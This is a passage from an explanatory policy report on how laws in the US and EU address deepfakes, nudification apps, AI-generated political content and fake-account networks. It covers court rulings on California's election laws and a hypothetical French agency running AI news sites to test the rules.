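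The criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act have produced a conviction. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 after using more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors, according to the office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the Act in the House. A court later sentenced him, James Strahler, to 15 years in prison (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes also included child sexual abuse material and threats of violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to the likely sentence for a single fake nude of an adult.

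Other lawmakers have tried to ban the software. From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Omnibus bans AI systems designed to make such images. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps but argues that the Minnesota law is unconstitutionally broad.

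None of these laws covers a forged video of a finance minister recommending an investment or of a candidate confessing to a crime. In the United States, attempts to regulate political fakes have come into conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

### Why a judge blocked California's election laws

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024. Federal judge John Mendez blocked both in August 2025, for different reasons.

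California's AB 2839 applied to people who shared the content. It allowed lawsuits over "materially deceptive" election material and let satirists post deepfakes only if they labelled them. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody, sued on the day the governor signed it. According to the court's earlier ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the state defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm.

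The First Amendment can protect even lies. Courts allow punishment for certain false statements, such as fraud and defamation, but Mendez held that AB 2839 went beyond both exceptions. Because the law treated speech differently according to its content, viewpoint and speaker, it had to pass strict scrutiny. Under this test, the most demanding in constitutional law, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

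Judge Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and California could point to the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, as the American Enterprise Institute notes in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. But the law failed that test because less restrictive means existed. He also found it too vague for people to know what it prohibited (*Kohls v. Bonta*). The labelling requirement did not save the law, since a compulsory label on a joke forces the comedian to speak and can spoil the joke. Mendez called the law "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm" (quoted in MLex, *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge*, 2025).

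A narrower law that punished only people who knowingly lie about when or where to vote might survive this reasoning, because it would look much more like a law against fraud. But it would not cover most of the political fakes of 2024 and 2026, since few of them concerned voting procedure.

AB 2655 put the burden on platforms instead. X Corp., the video site Rumble and the satirical Babylon Bee joined Kohls in challenging it, arguing that it forced platforms to censor users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The judge ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025)). He therefore did not need to decide the free-speech arguments.

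California appealed, and in March 2026 outside groups, including the Liberty Justice Center in *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026), were still filing briefs with the Ninth Circuit appeals court. A win for the state would not necessarily revive AB 2655, because the trial judge did not decide the constitutional claims and could still rule on them.

### Platform duties in Europe and the gap in the United States

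The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess every year how their services contribute to threats such as information manipulation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to give approved researchers access to data, as The Regulatory Review explains. To hold a platform liable for fake accounts, a regulator must show that the platform's system for dealing with them is inadequate, which takes far more evidence than finding one network of such accounts.

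Giving researchers access to data may prove as useful as requiring platforms to manage risk. Most counts of fake accounts come from the platforms, and researchers with independent data could check them. Outsiders have already used the EU's public database of moderation decisions to study how Instagram handles synthetic media.

American law has no equivalent. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign messages and said only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. Its authority covers candidates and their agents, so it does not extend to a private firm running fake accounts from abroad. The Justice Department has used sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws against foreign operations one at a time, and disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm in July 2024.

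Several states require automated accounts to identify themselves. Honest businesses can easily comply, but an operator selling fake supporters would ruin the product by labeling them, and the state must find the operator before it can enforce the law. These laws are also now uncertain, because in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, a month after an executive order on replacing them with national policy (Alston & Bird).

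### Testing the rules on a French agency

Suppose a French agency runs 70 unlabelled AI news sites for a foreign client, much as LKM Company may have done. Its software publishes political articles in many languages under invented names, and fake accounts on X promote the articles.

Article 50 is the rule that applies most directly to the agency. The agency's articles inform the public about politics and nobody reviews them, so each one published since 2 August 2026 needs a label. It is less clear whether an AI-generated portrait of an invented reporter needs one, because the definition of a deepfake refers to people who exist.

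The agency could try to avoid the label by hiring a reviewer. At $10 an hour and three minutes an article, checking 8,913 articles would cost about $4,500. Authorities might not accept a three-minute check as editorial control, but they would have to prove what happened inside the agency. The expected cost of a fine may not be much higher than the cost of the reviewer. A €100,000 fine with a one-in-twenty chance of being imposed costs €5,000 on average.

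Even if the agency labeled its articles, readers would learn only that AI wrote them, not that the reporters were invented or that a foreign client had paid for them.

| Party | Rules that apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | AI Act: label unreviewed political text | The hidden client and the invented reporters |
| Model developer | AI Act: put machine-readable marks in the output | Any general duty to find out what a customer publishes |
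| Platform | Digital Services Act: assess and manage the risk from fake networks | Automatic liability for this particular network |
| Client | Possibly foreign-agent or sanctions law, if the campaign targets Americans | Anyone who merely pays and stays abroad |

The developer's marks would help only if they remained after the agency's software pasted the text into a web page. An agency using a downloaded model could leave the marks out.

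In the United States, the reasoning in the Rytr order suggests that selling a general writing tool is lawful, but that a supplier may be liable if it has reason to know a customer is using the tool to deceive consumers. This standard can put a developer that investigates its customers at a disadvantage, because it acquires knowledge that a less careful competitor can avoid. The FTC Act also concerns commerce, so it fits an agency that promotes supplements much better than one that promotes political messages.

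The client is the hardest party for regulators to reach, even though the campaign is run for its benefit. Neither European Act is aimed at someone who commissions content without supplying or using the AI system. Rules on political advertising might apply if an authority could show that the articles were paid advertising, which requires a contract or a payment record. Anthropic could read the agency's prompts but still could not identify a customer.

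### From cases to changes in conduct

Regulators have brought cases over fake reviews and intimate images. These cases establish that someone broke the law or agreed to settle, but not that other companies have changed their behavior. The FTC has not published a before-and-after count of fake reviews alongside its cases, or the share of removal requests that platforms complete within 48 hours.

In an early measurement of labelling, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked posts by real users in September 2026 and found a platform label on only about a third of the deepfakes they identified. The result is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the law, because Article 50 had only recently taken effect and the grace period for marks had not ended. The researchers also counted platforms' labels, whereas the Act places the duty of visible labelling on whoever uses the AI system.

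A later count would need a comparison outside Europe, because platforms were already improving their detectors. Suppose the labelled share of deepfakes rises from 33% to 50% in Europe and from 33% to 45% in countries without such a law. The law would then account for about five points of Europe's 17-point rise. That estimate could be too low if platforms applied their European system everywhere, because the law would then have raised labelling in the comparison countries too.
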